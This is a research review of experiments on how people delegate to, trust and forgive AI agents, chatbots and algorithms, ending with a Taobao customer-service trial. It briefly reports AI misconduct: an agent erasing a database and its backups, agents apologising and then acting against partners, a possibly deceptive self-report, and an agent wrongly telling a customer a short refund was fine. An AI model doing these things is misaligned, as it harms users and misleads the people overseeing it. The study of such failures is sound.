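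About half the participants could edit the agent's plan before it ran, and the others had to accept it. In each group, some participants then approved or corrected each action, while the rest left the execution to the agent. The plans for the currency, credit card and repair tasks contained flaws, and the other three plans were correct.

People trusted nearly all of the plans. Among participants who could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce a correct outcome, and between 81% and 97% trusted each correct one. Across all participants, trust in a plan correlated only 0.06 with the plan's quality and −0.29 with perceived risk, so people were somewhat warier when a task felt risky but hardly any warier when the plan was bad. He and colleagues write in their abstract that users easily come to "mistrust" the agents, meaning that users trust them wrongly. Dizon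 and colleagues cite the study as evidence that trust diminishes when a plan is merely plausible, which is nearly the opposite of what happened.

In the currency task, a plausible plan failed because it put the two exchanges the user wanted into a single step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. At least 80% of the people who could not edit this plan trusted it, and none of them got a correct result. Among those who could edit it, 10% to 13% got a correct result.

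Editing also made some good plans worse. When the agent executed the alarm task by itself, it succeeded 95% of the time with its original plan and 75% of the time after participants had been able to edit it. Across all six tasks, the four groups had success rates between 47% and 56%, with no significant difference between them. Involvement in both stages made the work more mentally demanding and did not significantly improve how well trust matched results.

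He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as misplaced whenever the plan fell short of their top rating, which is somewhat harsh. The credit card plan scored 3 out of 5, but the agent completed the task correctly in 78% of fully automatic attempts, so trusting the plan was not obviously a mistake. The plan for the trip to Japan, by contrast, was correct, and 81% of the people who left everything to the agent trusted it, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Only 6% of automatic attempts succeeded, compared with 23% when people could correct the agent along the way. Reviewing the plan could not have caught this mistake, because it happened later.

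Newer agents write much better plans than GPT-3.5 did, so users will see fewer flawed ones. But the remaining flaws may be harder to catch, because users have less reason to look for them when one plan in 50 is flawed than when every second plan is.

A compromise is to have people check at a few points during the task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested this with 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played the cooking video game Overcooked. Sometimes they checked the work only at the end. At other times the agent also paused for checks at points chosen by a formula, which weighed the time a check takes against the expected time needed to find a mistake and redo the later steps.

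The extra checks reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. Most of the saving came from tasks in which the agent made a mistake early, which took about 29% less time with the checks. Tasks with late mistakes took slightly longer. The agent made a mistake in every trial in this comparison, so the checks would save less time with a more reliable agent. One participant in a pilot study said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself".

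### Is it the task or the person?

Dizon and colleagues conclude that delegation depends more on the user than on the task, while Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust to the task. Both can be true, because people who differ widely in how much they trust or delegate can still all change by the same amount from one task to another.

The students' ratings of OpenClaw also varied more than the averages suggest. They largely agreed that the email needed approval, but agreed much less about which tasks to trust the agent with. A rough calculation from the paper's test statistics puts the average correlation between two students' rankings of the five tasks at about 0.41 for the wish for approval and 0.16 for trust.

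Privacy studies have compared the influence of the person and the situation more directly. In *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025), 169 people set limits on what an AI or human delegate could share in various situations, making nine judgments about what was acceptable in each. The same person's answers in two different situations matched 64% of the time, while two people's answers in the same situation matched 59% of the time. Random answers would match at least half the time, so neither the person nor the situation predicts these answers very well, and the person predicts them only slightly better.

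The balance may differ from person to person. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), most participants made consistent decisions about data within a given domain. The ten least consistent participants all rated privacy as very important, and eight of them had low or moderate trust in AI. They seem to have judged each kind of data separately, so their apparent inconsistency may reflect close attention to the task. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also adjusted how closely they watched their agents according to risk, complexity, trust and time pressure.

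In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a survey of 289 US adults by Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), communication was among the areas in which people were most willing to hand work to AI. This does not necessarily contradict the email study, because Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of a task the AI should do, not whether it should show a message before sending it. People who want an agent to write all their emails may still want to press send themselves.

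The most likely explanation is that people's habits largely determine how much they use an assistant, while the task has more influence on how much they want to see before it acts. This is a guess, because neither the OpenClaw study nor the content-system study measured both in the same people.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Pochampally and colleagues call for a study that varies reversibility and visibility independently while holding stakes constant. A good version would also vary the stakes and use one kind of action throughout, to avoid comparing an email with a file search.

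An experiment could have an agent submit short written answers for participants, who earn money if the answers are good. Each answer would be either reversible, so that the participant can withdraw and replace it for a day, or irreversible, so that it locks at once. It would also be either visible, so that a named person reads it and knows who sent it, or marked by a computer and read by nobody. Either $1 or $20 of the participant's pay would depend on the result. Each participant would face all eight combinations in random order, and the agent would make the same share of mistakes in each.

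Before each answer, the participant would choose between writing it herself, delegating it with a preview and delegating it without one. The preview should take a few seconds, so that she has a reason to skip it. The researchers would record whether she read the preview and caught the planted mistakes, and would also collect the usual ratings. They could then compare what people say they want with what they do. In half the trials, the agent could propose the submission without being asked, which would test the finding by Adam and colleagues and the difference Yan found between requested and unrequested actions.

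Such a study would need about 40 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.3 points from any one factor, if approval ratings vary about as much as in the OpenClaw study and half of that variation lies between people, as it did for messages in the content system. Testing whether reversibility matters more when someone else is watching would take about 150 participants for an effect of the same size. Both numbers would be higher if people differed substantially in how they react to the factors. Each participant should also experience every combination of factors at least twice, on different days, so that the researchers can tell a lasting dislike of visible actions from a passing mood.

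Even then, a visible action is never completely reversible, because a reader who has seen a bad answer can't forget it. The researchers could partly deal with this by asking participants how reversible each submission felt.

If people mainly fear irreversible actions, a short delay in which they can cancel an agent's email might replace many approval prompts. If they mainly fear what others will see, they would probably still want to read the email before it is sent, because a delay protects them only if they check the message in time.

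## Experiments on errors, repair and undoing

Anyone who uses an agent for long enough will see it make a mistake, and may then stop using it. The best-known experiments on how people react to such mistakes are older than AI agents and used statistical models that made forecasts. The models didn't act for participants, but participants' pay depended on whose forecasts they relied on.

### Leaving an algorithm after seeing it err

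*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five such studies. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates, using data such as test scores and work experience. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and learned the right answer after each one. Others made 15 predictions themselves, either alone or alongside the model, and the rest skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, earning $1 for each prediction within 5 percentile points of the truth.

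The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, while their own predictions would have earned them $1.38. But people who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it alongside a human forecaster, and across the five studies 83% of them had seen the model do better than the human. Seeing the human make mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better.

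Part of the reaction is sensible, because the model was wrong by about 23 percentile points on average and some people had probably expected better. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. But people who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the human, and most of them made the mistake of choosing the human, whose predictions were worse.

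The effect was weaker in a task where the model had a larger advantage. When people ranked US states by airline passengers, they made almost twice as much error as the model. By a rough calculation from the published test statistics, the correlation between seeing both forecasters perform and rejecting the model was 0.15 in the larger airline study, compared with 0.38 in the first study. The model's advantage may not explain the whole difference, because the airline study also used online workers and a single paid forecast.

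### A small amount of control

The same researchers, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, then tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). They told 288 people that a model's predictions of students' maths scores were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When people had to use the predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions.

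A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how far they could move each prediction:

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 points | 68% |
| 5 points | 71% |
| 10 points | 71% |

Letting people change the model's predictions by up to two points raised use of the model almost as much as letting them change predictions by up to ten, even though two points can't correct much when the average error is 17.5. People with some control also made more accurate predictions, because more of them used the model.

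In these two experiments, people had only read that the model was imperfect. In a third, 818 people worked with its predictions and saw their results before choosing a method for the next round. Those who had been allowed to adjust the predictions were more likely to choose the model again, so the benefit can last even after people have seen some errors.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with forecasts of bicycle rentals. Letting people adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes raised the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. Showing people how the model worked did not significantly change the share who chose it, which was 63.9% with this information and 60.2% without. Not all adjustments were harmful. Of the 280 participants, 68 were more accurate than the model, and 67 of those had seen its forecasts.

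Adjusting a forecast is more like editing an agent's draft than undoing its mistake, since the correction comes before anything happens. It is also a little worrying that people were insensitive to how much control they had. This did no harm in these experiments because the model was usually better than the people. But an undo button that works on very few actions might reassure users almost as much as one that works on most, and they might then delegate things it can't undo.

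### Where the aversion weakens

People don't always start out averse to algorithms. Collins, in *Algorithm aversion*, quotes the abstract of a 2019 paper by Logg and colleagues, who found that people often prefer algorithmic advice. This preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, as they did in four of the five studies from 2015. But that choice can't fully explain the aversion in the 2015 studies, because in the fifth study seeing the model's mistakes also made people more likely to choose another person's forecasts.

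A meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, which MIT Sloan summarises, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't need a personal approach. This explains general preferences better than reactions to errors, but it suggests that a visible mistake should matter most when it makes people doubt that the AI is better than a person. Another meta-analysis, reported in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice Over AI and What Policymakers Should Know*, found that people who had to decide whether to follow advice strongly preferred human advice. The preference faded among people who only evaluated the advice, so people's opinions about somebody else's AI may not reliably predict what they will do with their own.

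Whether the algorithm improves also seems to matter. In an experiment that Sun (2020) presented as a conference poster, people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but trust returned when both they and the algorithm could learn from their errors. An agent might likewise regain trust if it remembers corrections, though presumably not if it repeats the same mistake.

Unlike forecasting models, agents also talk to their users. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that conversation could help people judge an assistant's competence, but could also mislead them through rhetoric or appeals to authority. People might therefore keep using an agent that argues well after mistakes that would have made them abandon a forecasting model.

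### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

Much of the research on repairing trust after a machine's failure uses robots. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives examples of what a robot can say after delivering to the wrong room. The robot can explain that it mixed up the room numbers, deny the mistake and blame the information it received, or apologise and promise that it won't happen again.

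In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot was 65.3 at the start, 76.5 after it delivered materials successfully and 57.0 after it failed. After it apologised with a sad face, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In a later task, the same response to a failure recovered 38%. These before-and-after figures don't separate the effect of the apology from any recovery that would have happened with time alone.

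Experiments have produced mixed results on which response to an error works best. According to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), an apology combined with an explanation is among the most effective responses. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes experiments in which apologies that accepted blame worked better than denials, and a denial could be worse than no response. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which the explanation that worked best blamed outside factors.

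These results are compatible, because a robot can admit that a delivery went wrong and still give an outside cause. However, the most reassuring explanation may be false. If an agent misreads its instructions and blames the website, the user may go back to trusting it with tasks it can't do.

If a robot promises to do better and then fails again, trust falls further than if it had said nothing after the first failure. According to Safety+Health's *'Three strikes'*, Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that made mistakes at certain points and then tried to repair their trust with apologies, explanations, denials or promises. After three mistakes, none of these worked.

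Robert described this in a University of Michigan statement as a possible limit on when trust can be fully restored. Three is not necessarily a general rule. *When Robots Say No* points out that trust may have had too little time to recover between mistakes, whereas someone who uses an agent daily might see three mistakes in a year. Esterwood worries more generally that a robot that has improved may never get the chance to show it. Lee and See identified the same problem, that people can't learn how well a machine acts without letting it act.

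Apologies from language models have had less testing. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. People broadly preferred the explanatory ones, but disagreed about the right apology for a hallucination, in which the chatbot makes something up. Everyone received an apology, so the results don't show whether apologising was better than just correcting the answer. In *When customers know it's AI*, an experiment on complaints about food delivery, people reacted badly to human-like language in emotionally charged cases, especially once they knew that an AI had written it, and they thought its empathy was fake.

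### Do people come back?

Most of these experiments measured what people felt or preferred. A person can forgive an agent's mistake and still do the next task themselves, so people who regain trust in an agent won't necessarily use it again.

The best evidence on later use comes from *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019), which reports an experiment with 1.5 million Uber customers whose trips had taken longer than estimated. Three of the four authors worked for Uber at the time. A late trip without an apology reduced a customer's later spending on Uber by an estimated 5–10%. An apology in words alone had little effect and sometimes made things worse. An apology with a $5 coupon increased later spending, even after subtracting the cost of the coupon, and the benefit was still detectable three months later. The same coupon had a smaller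 effect when Uber sent it at a random time, so the discount alone doesn't explain the gain.

Their explanation is that an apology is informative only if it costs something. In their model, a firm apologises if

(profit from keeping the customer) × (increase in the chance that she stays) > cost of the apology.

A reliable firm has more to gain from paying for a coupon than an unreliable one, because it can expect to keep a customer for a long time, while the unreliable firm expects her to discover that it is unreliable and leave. If apologising is free, both firms do it, and the apology doesn't help her tell them apart. The model also allows an apology to imply a promise, which may be why repeated apologies after several late rides made matters worse.

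An AI agent can write a fluent apology with almost no effort, so users should learn very little from it. *From Apology to Action* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which language-model agents played against each other and could take on some of each other's penalty points as compensation. An agent might apologise, compensate its partner and then act against it anyway. Payment is a better signal when the payer has a reputation to protect, as Uber does, so a refund from the company behind an agent is probably better evidence for users than anything the agent writes.

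Compensation also helps when a company's chatbot handles a failure. In two experiments in *Who did what and when?*, customers were less satisfied and less willing to return when a chatbot dealt with a failure than when an employee did. The difference was smaller when customers received economic compensation than when they received a symbolic gesture. However, willingness to return is only an intention.

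### Ways to stop, limit or reverse an action

An apology leaves the wrong email in the professor's inbox. Some safeguards can prevent a mistake or undo it, but each covers only certain actions:

| Safeguard | What it can catch | Cost to the user | What it can't reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | Visible errors in a draft or plan | Time to read it | Anything already sent or done |
| Approval prompt | Actions the user doesn't want | An interruption | Actions she approved by mistake |
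| Delayed sending | Errors she notices during the delay | Slower messages | Messages after the delay ends |
| Spending cap | Purchases above the limit | Blocked purchases she wanted | Purchases below the limit |
| Checkpoint and rollback | Damage to files or settings | Possible loss of later work | Emails, payments and leaked information |
| Activity log | Actions she didn't know about | Time to read it | Everything, since it only keeps a record |

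An approval prompt doesn't always include a full preview. For example, a prompt to approve "an email to your professor" would not show a wrong date in the text. Previews are harder to provide in long tasks, because the agent often can't draft a later message until it gets a reply to an earlier one. Previews also only help if users read them carefully.

With delayed sending, the agent queues a message, and the system sends it after a set time unless the user cancels it. If she checks the queue once an hour and messages enter it at random times, a ten-minute delay lets her see only one in six before they are sent. Notifying her of each message would help, but it would interrupt her almost as much as an approval prompt. The remaining difference is that if she does nothing, a delayed message is sent and one that needs approval is not. Delayed sending therefore suits messages that are usually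 right and would do little harm if wrong.

With a spending cap, the payment system refuses any purchase over the limit, whether or not the user wanted it. A cap of $100 per purchase would still allow 20 unwanted purchases of $50, so the user also needs a limit on the total. Even a crude cap can be worthwhile. In the earlier worked example, with a 95% success rate and only 20% of mistakes reversible, delegating would break even with a cap that reduced the loss from each irreversible mistake from ten hours to just under seven.

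Checkpoints come closest to a true undo. The system saves a copy of the files before the agent starts, and the user can restore it if something goes wrong. Suppose the agent damages a folder at ten o'clock, and the user writes two pages there at eleven and notices the damage at noon. Restoring the whole folder would also delete the two new pages. Undoing only the agent's changes avoids this, unless the user's later work depends on them. The agent also must not be able to delete the saved copy, since one company's agent erased its database and all the backups.

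Rollback can undo changes only inside the system that saved the earlier state. If a shopping agent has ordered a television, restoring its files to yesterday's state won't cancel the order. A return is a new transaction, and the shop has to agree to it. Rollback also can't make someone forget private information that the agent has sent them.

An activity log helps the user find out what needs undoing. Pochampally and colleagues suggest a running list of the files an agent reads and changes, so that users don't have to approve each action. They warn that people ignore a log that is too detailed. The system that carries out the actions should write the log, since an agent's own account may be wrong or deceptive.

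The user experiments by Yan, by He and colleagues, and by Pochampally and colleagues concerned plans, previews and approvals. They don't show how many mistakes people would catch with a delay or a rollback, or whether having one would make them delegate more. The forecasting experiments make more delegation plausible, but also suggest that people may pay little attention to how much protection they are getting.

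### Can a mistake make people more loyal?

The service recovery paradox, a more optimistic idea from marketing, holds that customers can end up more satisfied after a failure and an excellent recovery than if nothing had gone wrong. If this were true of AI agents, an occasional mistake that the agent's maker handled well would do no lasting harm to acceptance.

de Matos, Henrique and Rossi (2007), in *Service Recovery Paradox*, combined 21 studies of the effect, none of them about AI agents. A positive correlation in their results means that customers responded better after a failure with a strong recovery than after no failure:

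| Outcome | Average correlation | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.125 | 18 |
| Intention to buy again | −0.072 | 12 |
| Word of mouth | −0.080 | 6 |
| Company image | −0.084 | 2 |

Only the result for satisfaction was statistically significant, and its correlation of 0.125 is small, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation if the groups are of equal size. The effect came largely from hotels, where the correlation averaged 0.495 across four samples, compared with 0.044 for restaurants and −0.057 for other services. De Matos and colleagues left out one study of about 48,000 people because it would have dominated the average.

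So a good recovery may make some customers happier, but there is no sign that it makes them more likely to return. These studies also compared no failure with a failure followed by a strong recovery, which many customers never get. Earlier research suggests that the paradox is more likely when the failure is minor and the customer's first, and when she thinks it is unlikely to happen again. Agents may often fail to meet the last condition, because a user has little reason to expect the same software to behave differently next time unless someone has corrected it.

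No study appears to have tested the paradox directly with AI agents. *Exploring the relationship between chatbots, service failure recovery and customer loyalty* (Ozuem, Ranfagni and colleagues, 2024) describes the existing studies of chatbot-led recovery as inconclusive. The closest evidence above, from the robot that apologised with a sad face, suggests the opposite of the paradox. Trust was about 11 points lower after the failed delivery and apology than after the successful delivery, and the difference was about 12 points in the other task.

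## Experiments on why customers avoid chatbots

Customers often try to get past a company's chatbot before it has made a mistake. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) argue that customers mainly dislike the process of having to try the bot first and, if it fails, queue for a person anyway. Algorithm aversion after errors may also explain some of the avoidance, since many people have used a bad chatbot elsewhere.

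The researchers first surveyed 400 people in the United States, in June 2022 and July 2023. About half described a recent contact with a chatbot, and the rest described one with a human employee. More than three quarters of the chatbot users waited less than a minute, compared with at most a third of those who dealt with staff. But the chatbots resolved 34% of requests in 2022 and 42% in 2023, while staff resolved 79% and 87%.

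Most people who prefer staff gave a practical reason. In the second wave, 54% of respondents said they prefer staff because staff can handle more complicated requests, and only 16% because they like dealing with a human. Another 12% prefer chatbots because they don't like dealing with a human. Shoppers would also rather use a chatbot to buy embarrassing products such as diarrhoea medicine, according to Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business.

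These success rates are a poor guide to the bots of 2026, which probably solve more problems. Comparing the rates for bots and staff is also unreliable, because customers may take different problems to each.

### When trying the bot saves time

Kagan and colleagues treat the chatbot as the first stage of a gatekeeper process, a service in which the first stage may fail and pass the customer to a second, expert stage. If p is the chance that the bot solves the problem, then

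time with staff = queue + service

average time with the bot = bot's own stage + (1 − p) × (queue + service).

Suppose each stage takes 20 seconds. Going straight to staff takes 40 seconds. Trying the bot first takes 20 seconds if it works and 60 if it doesn't. If p is the probability that the bot works, trying it first also takes 40 seconds on average at p = 0.5, and 30 seconds at p = 0.75.

If customers face the same queue and service after the bot fails as they would by going straight to staff, the bot saves time on average only when the conversation with it is shorter than its success rate multiplied by the time it takes to reach and talk to staff. At the success rates in the survey, a three-minute conversation with a bot would save time only if reaching and talking to staff took more than about seven to nine minutes. More than half of the chatbot conversations in the survey lasted at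 least three minutes. Many of those customers may have lost time by using the bot, so their reluctance to use it again could be sensible.

The model also makes the chatbot look better by assuming that staff solve every problem it passes on. In the survey, 13% to 17% of chatbot users never got their problem solved, and another 14% to 30% had to call a different number. The model also leaves out wrong answers that customers believe, which could do them far more harm than waiting in a second queue.

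### How far choices fell short

To find out whether people choose the faster option, the researchers ran an experiment on the recruitment site Prolific. They analyzed data from 597 people, who each made 33 choices between going straight to a single server and first trying one that might fail. The choices varied in the first server's success rate, the length of its stage and the queue after a failure. The software then picked three of the choices for participants to sit through before they could collect a fixed payment, so choosing a slower option meant waiting longer for the same money.

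People used the bot more when it was faster or more reliable. But in the choices where it would have saved time on average, only 30% to 90% of people chose it, whereas everyone would have if they had only wanted to minimize their average time. Kagan and colleagues use the term "gatekeeper aversion" for avoiding a gatekeeper process even when it would save time on average.

The 70-point gap is less serious than it sounds. With 20-second stages, the bot saved at most 10 seconds on average, and only 2 seconds in some choices. People presumably ignored the small savings most often.

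A better measure of the aversion is how often the bot had to succeed before people would use it. In the online appendix, Kagan and colleagues estimate how much participants disliked a second spent in each stage. A rough calculation from these estimates suggests that a typical participant would be indifferent between the bot and staff when the bot succeeded 64% of the time, although at 50% the two options would already take the same time on average.

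### Transfers, uncertain waits and algorithms

The experiment had three versions, which added possible reasons for avoiding the bot one at a time:

| Version | Reasons to avoid the first server | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, fixed times | A transfer to a second server | People chose it in 4.5 of 11 choices with short waits and 4.3 with long ones, when pure time-saving predicts 5.5 |
| No labels, uncertain times | A transfer and an uncertain wait | People chose it significantly less |
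| Labels for staff and chatbot, uncertain times | A transfer, an uncertain wait and an algorithm | No significant further fall with short waits, but a fall with long ones |

In the first version, both options took a known time, so risk can't explain why some participants avoided the slightly faster one. On average, they wanted to save about 2 seconds out of 40 before they would accept the transfer. More people avoided the transfer when the wait was uncertain. That can be reasonable, since a customer with a meeting in five minutes may prefer a certain wait of four minutes to one that could take two or eight.

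Part of the apparent dislike of transfers may be a dislike of effort. Participants had to press keys while being served, and the estimates in the appendix imply that they disliked a second of service about a quarter more than a second in the queue. At p = 0.5, the bot option averages 30 seconds of service and 10 seconds of queueing, while going straight to staff involves 20 seconds of each. By the same rough calculation, this difference accounts for about a third of the bot's disadvantage.

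The label "chatbot" made no detectable difference when the stages averaged 20 seconds. When they averaged 40 seconds, the label reduced use of the bot (p = 0.046). This is weak evidence because the test was one-sided, meaning it could detect only a reduction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

Two preliminary tests also found no preference for humans when the process was the same. In one, 113 people spent 20 seconds with a "live agent" and 20 with a "chatbot", then picked one for another 40 seconds. The human was picked by 49.56% of them. In the other, 100 people chose between two gatekeeper processes with the same 50% success rate, and 49% chose the one that began with a human. Samples of this size have a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points, so the tests could have missed a modest preference.

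The "live agent" in all of these tests was only a label and some pictures. When Kagan and colleagues had research assistants chat with participants in real time, use of the bot fell by 7 points, even though the stages were short. In another version, nobody spoke to a real person, but participants held down a button for "staff" and pressed keys for the bot, and use of the bot fell by 9.9 points.

Kagan and colleagues interpret both results as algorithm aversion that labels alone had failed to bring out. This interpretation is doubtful for the button result. When they asked a separate group about the two actions without labels, 31% said holding the button felt more like dealing with a human and 27% said pressing keys did, which is not a significant difference. People may find it easier to hold a button. The real conversations are better evidence that some people prefer humans, though participants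 may also have welcomed a short chat as a break from a dull experiment.

*Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the published version of the research, keeps the main argument. According to its abstract, gatekeeper aversion is a key reason for low chatbot use, and algorithm aversion can add to it. People also use the chatbot less when the stakes are higher and when the difference between human and machine is more realistic.

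### Ways to get more people to use the bot

The 2025 version also tested whether companies could increase use of the bot by showing people the average total time for each option. This had no significant effect when waits were short, but raised use by up to 20 points when they were long. This suggests that some of the aversion comes from the difficulty of working out the average, because people who simply hated transfers would have little reason to change their minds after seeing it.

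One bot admitted when it couldn't solve a problem, while another always offered a solution, right or wrong. When waits were short, use of the bot that admitted failure was 5 to 10 points higher in the choices where it saved time. Admitting failure made no significant difference when waits were long.

The honest bot reported that it had failed only at the end of its stage, so its honesty saved no time. In the example with 20-second stages and p = 0.5, a bot that immediately recognised which problems it could not solve would cut the average time from 40 seconds to 30, as much as raising its success rate to 75%. Kagan and colleagues recommend telling customers which requests suit a chatbot, but they did not test this kind of early warning.

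*When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (American Marketing Association, 2021) reports that angry customers are less satisfied when they deal with humanlike chatbots. It advises companies whose customers tend to be angry to play down what these bots can do.

A third remedy is to let customers reach staff sooner after the bot fails. In the experiment, people chose the bot more often when the queue after a failure was shorter, but the researchers did not report a separate test of this at long waits. They used their estimates of customers' preferences to model a service centre. In the model, if bot users waited 10% less for staff than people who went straight to staff, the company's maximum saving on staffing costs was 11.5% to 14.7%, depending on how good the bot was. All three remedies together could save up to 19.7%.

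These savings are simulated, and they go to the company. The model also held the average queue constant in this comparison, so customers who went straight to staff waited longer, and the remedy works partly by making that option worse. The published abstract uses an illustrative case to show how companies that ignore customers' aversions make poor investment and staffing decisions, but it does not mention the remedies.

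The experiments did not test one promising remedy, a better handover. *Customer Service Operations* (Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, 2025) reports a survey in which customers preferred a "warm" transfer, where the first worker passes on the details, to a "cold" one, even if it meant a longer wait. Chatbots have usually made cold transfers, so customers had to explain everything again. This seems easier to fix than most of a bot's other faults, since the bot already has a written record of the conversation.

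### Bots as a sign of cost-cutting

Customers may also resent a bot because they believe the company is using it to cut costs at their expense. Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023) propose this explanation in *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots*, which found that people rated a service lower when a bot provided it, even when the service was identical.

The University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers even when they work as well as humans* (2023) describes six field and laboratory experiments. The researchers randomly assigned people to humans or bots for tasks such as ordering coffee and dealing with a phone company, and told some participants that their chatbot was a human. People who thought they were dealing with a bot gave lower ratings whether or not they were right, so the quality of the service can't explain the difference.

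The penalty was moderate. *How to get people to like your chatbot*, a summary by the marketing newsletter Science Says, reports a penalty of 8.8% for a robot taking orders in a Dutch coffee shop and 8.46% in an online experiment, on a combined measure of satisfaction and willingness to recommend the company.

Castelo and colleagues found that the penalty disappeared when the company passed its savings on to customers through lower prices. This fits the cost-cutting explanation, but a discount pleases people whatever they think of the company's motives. According to Science Says, the researchers compared a bot and a 20% discount with a human and no discount. Giving the same discount to some customers served by a human would show whether the discount helps more when a bot provides the service.

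In one experiment, customers rated the bot higher than the human when it was clearly better, answering every question and working much faster. Customers evidently accept automation that saves a company money if they get some of the benefit.

### Which explanation matters more?

Kagan and colleagues recorded which option people chose before they were served, while Castelo and colleagues asked how satisfied people were afterwards. A customer might choose a bot because it is quick and still think less of the company for using one.

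Each design also left out most of the conditions the other explanation requires. No company stood to save money in the waiting experiment, so participants had little reason to suspect cost-cutting. This could be why they showed no preference for the human when the processes were identical. Castelo and colleagues compared identical service, with no risk that a bot would fail and send the customer to a queue.

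The evidence supports the two-stage process better than cost-cutting as an explanation for the decision to avoid a bot. People avoided the two-stage option even when it had no label, and cost-cutting can't explain that because there was no bot and no company to blame. The survey answers also support the process explanation, though respondents could not choose "companies use chatbots to save money" as a reason for preferring staff.

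Cost-cutting probably matters more to how customers feel about a company that uses a bot than to whether they choose the bot. If a bot solved almost every problem but was no faster or cheaper for customers than staff, gatekeeper aversion should nearly vanish, while the resentment that Castelo and colleagues found could remain. An experiment could test this by varying the bot's failure rate and the company's stated reason for using it, then measuring both choice and satisfaction. It should include a human receptionist who fails as often as the bot, since people who mainly dislike the process should avoid the receptionist too.

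The explanations apply differently to personal agents. A person who chose her own agent has less reason to see it as someone else's cost-cutting. But an agent that tries a task and leaves it to her when it fails is still the first stage of a gatekeeper process. If she reacts as the participants did, she will want the agent to succeed noticeably more often than the break-even rate before she delegates, even when its failures only waste her time.

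### What waits of a few seconds can't show

The longest average waits in the experiment were under two minutes, and participants had no real problem to solve. Each choice also had only a one in 11 chance of being carried out, so picking the faster option saved participants less than two seconds on average, even in the version with long waits. Such small stakes could make people careless. Doubling the waits reduced use of the bot by a further 4.4 points, which suggests that the aversion is not just carelessness, but it would be rash to extend this trend to a 40-minute queue. A customer facing that wait might try almost anything else first, or might do other things while on hold.

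The participants also knew the bot's exact success rate, which real customers have to guess from their experience with other bots. People who had used chatbots outside the experiment chose the bot 13% to 26% more often than people who hadn't. This may mean that familiarity makes people more willing to choose a bot, or that people who dislike chatbots never become familiar with them. In a survey by Gartner (2026), only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, so one bad experience can stop customers from learning more about chatbots.

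Participants were paid to wait, and they lost only time if the bot failed. A customer trying to stop a fraudulent payment also worries about her money, and may get angrier each time she has to repeat herself. Castelo and colleagues studied more realistic cases, coffee orders and phone plans, but they measured reactions right after the service, not whether customers later left.

Above all, participants in the waiting experiment could always choose a human. Only 27% of chatbot users in the first wave of the survey and 39% in the second said the company had given them a choice. Everyone in the experiment was eventually served, so it can't show how many customers without that choice give up on a refund.

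## Randomised trials in live customer service

Trials in live customer service involve customers with real problems, but the company decides whether an AI agent or a person answers them. The trials therefore give little evidence about which one customers would choose. They can show how customers fare with each.

### An AI agent at Taobao

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a trial at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. Taobao has 380 million daily users, and its customer service operation includes 38,000 gig workers (Kardashian, *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Tuck School of Business, 2026). Taobao first deployed its AI agent in May 2024, and the trial ran from 15 to 31 August that year.

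Taobao randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to supervise the agent on chats that the company's software classed as suitable for AI. These workers answered all other chats themselves, and the remaining 345 workers answered every chat themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats from August, with the first two weeks as a baseline. Of these chats, 5.8% were classed as suitable for AI, and the agent handled about 11,500, less than 2% of the total.

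The agent ran on a large language model. It used the customer's orders and earlier chats to work out the problem, asked follow-up questions, and then followed one of Taobao's standard procedures, which set out what it could do and included reply templates. Most of its chats were about payments and promotions. Two automatic monitors checked for signs of frustration and for requests beyond the agent's abilities. Either monitor could transfer the chat to the supervising worker, who could also step in unprompted. Once the worker took over, they finished the chat.

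In one chat that the researchers reproduce, a customer asked why they had received a refund of only 598 after paying 653. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. A worker then took over, found a service fee that Taobao had not refunded, and paid the rest.

Giving workers the agent had these average effects:

| Outcome | Chats suitable for AI | Other chats | All chats |
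|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
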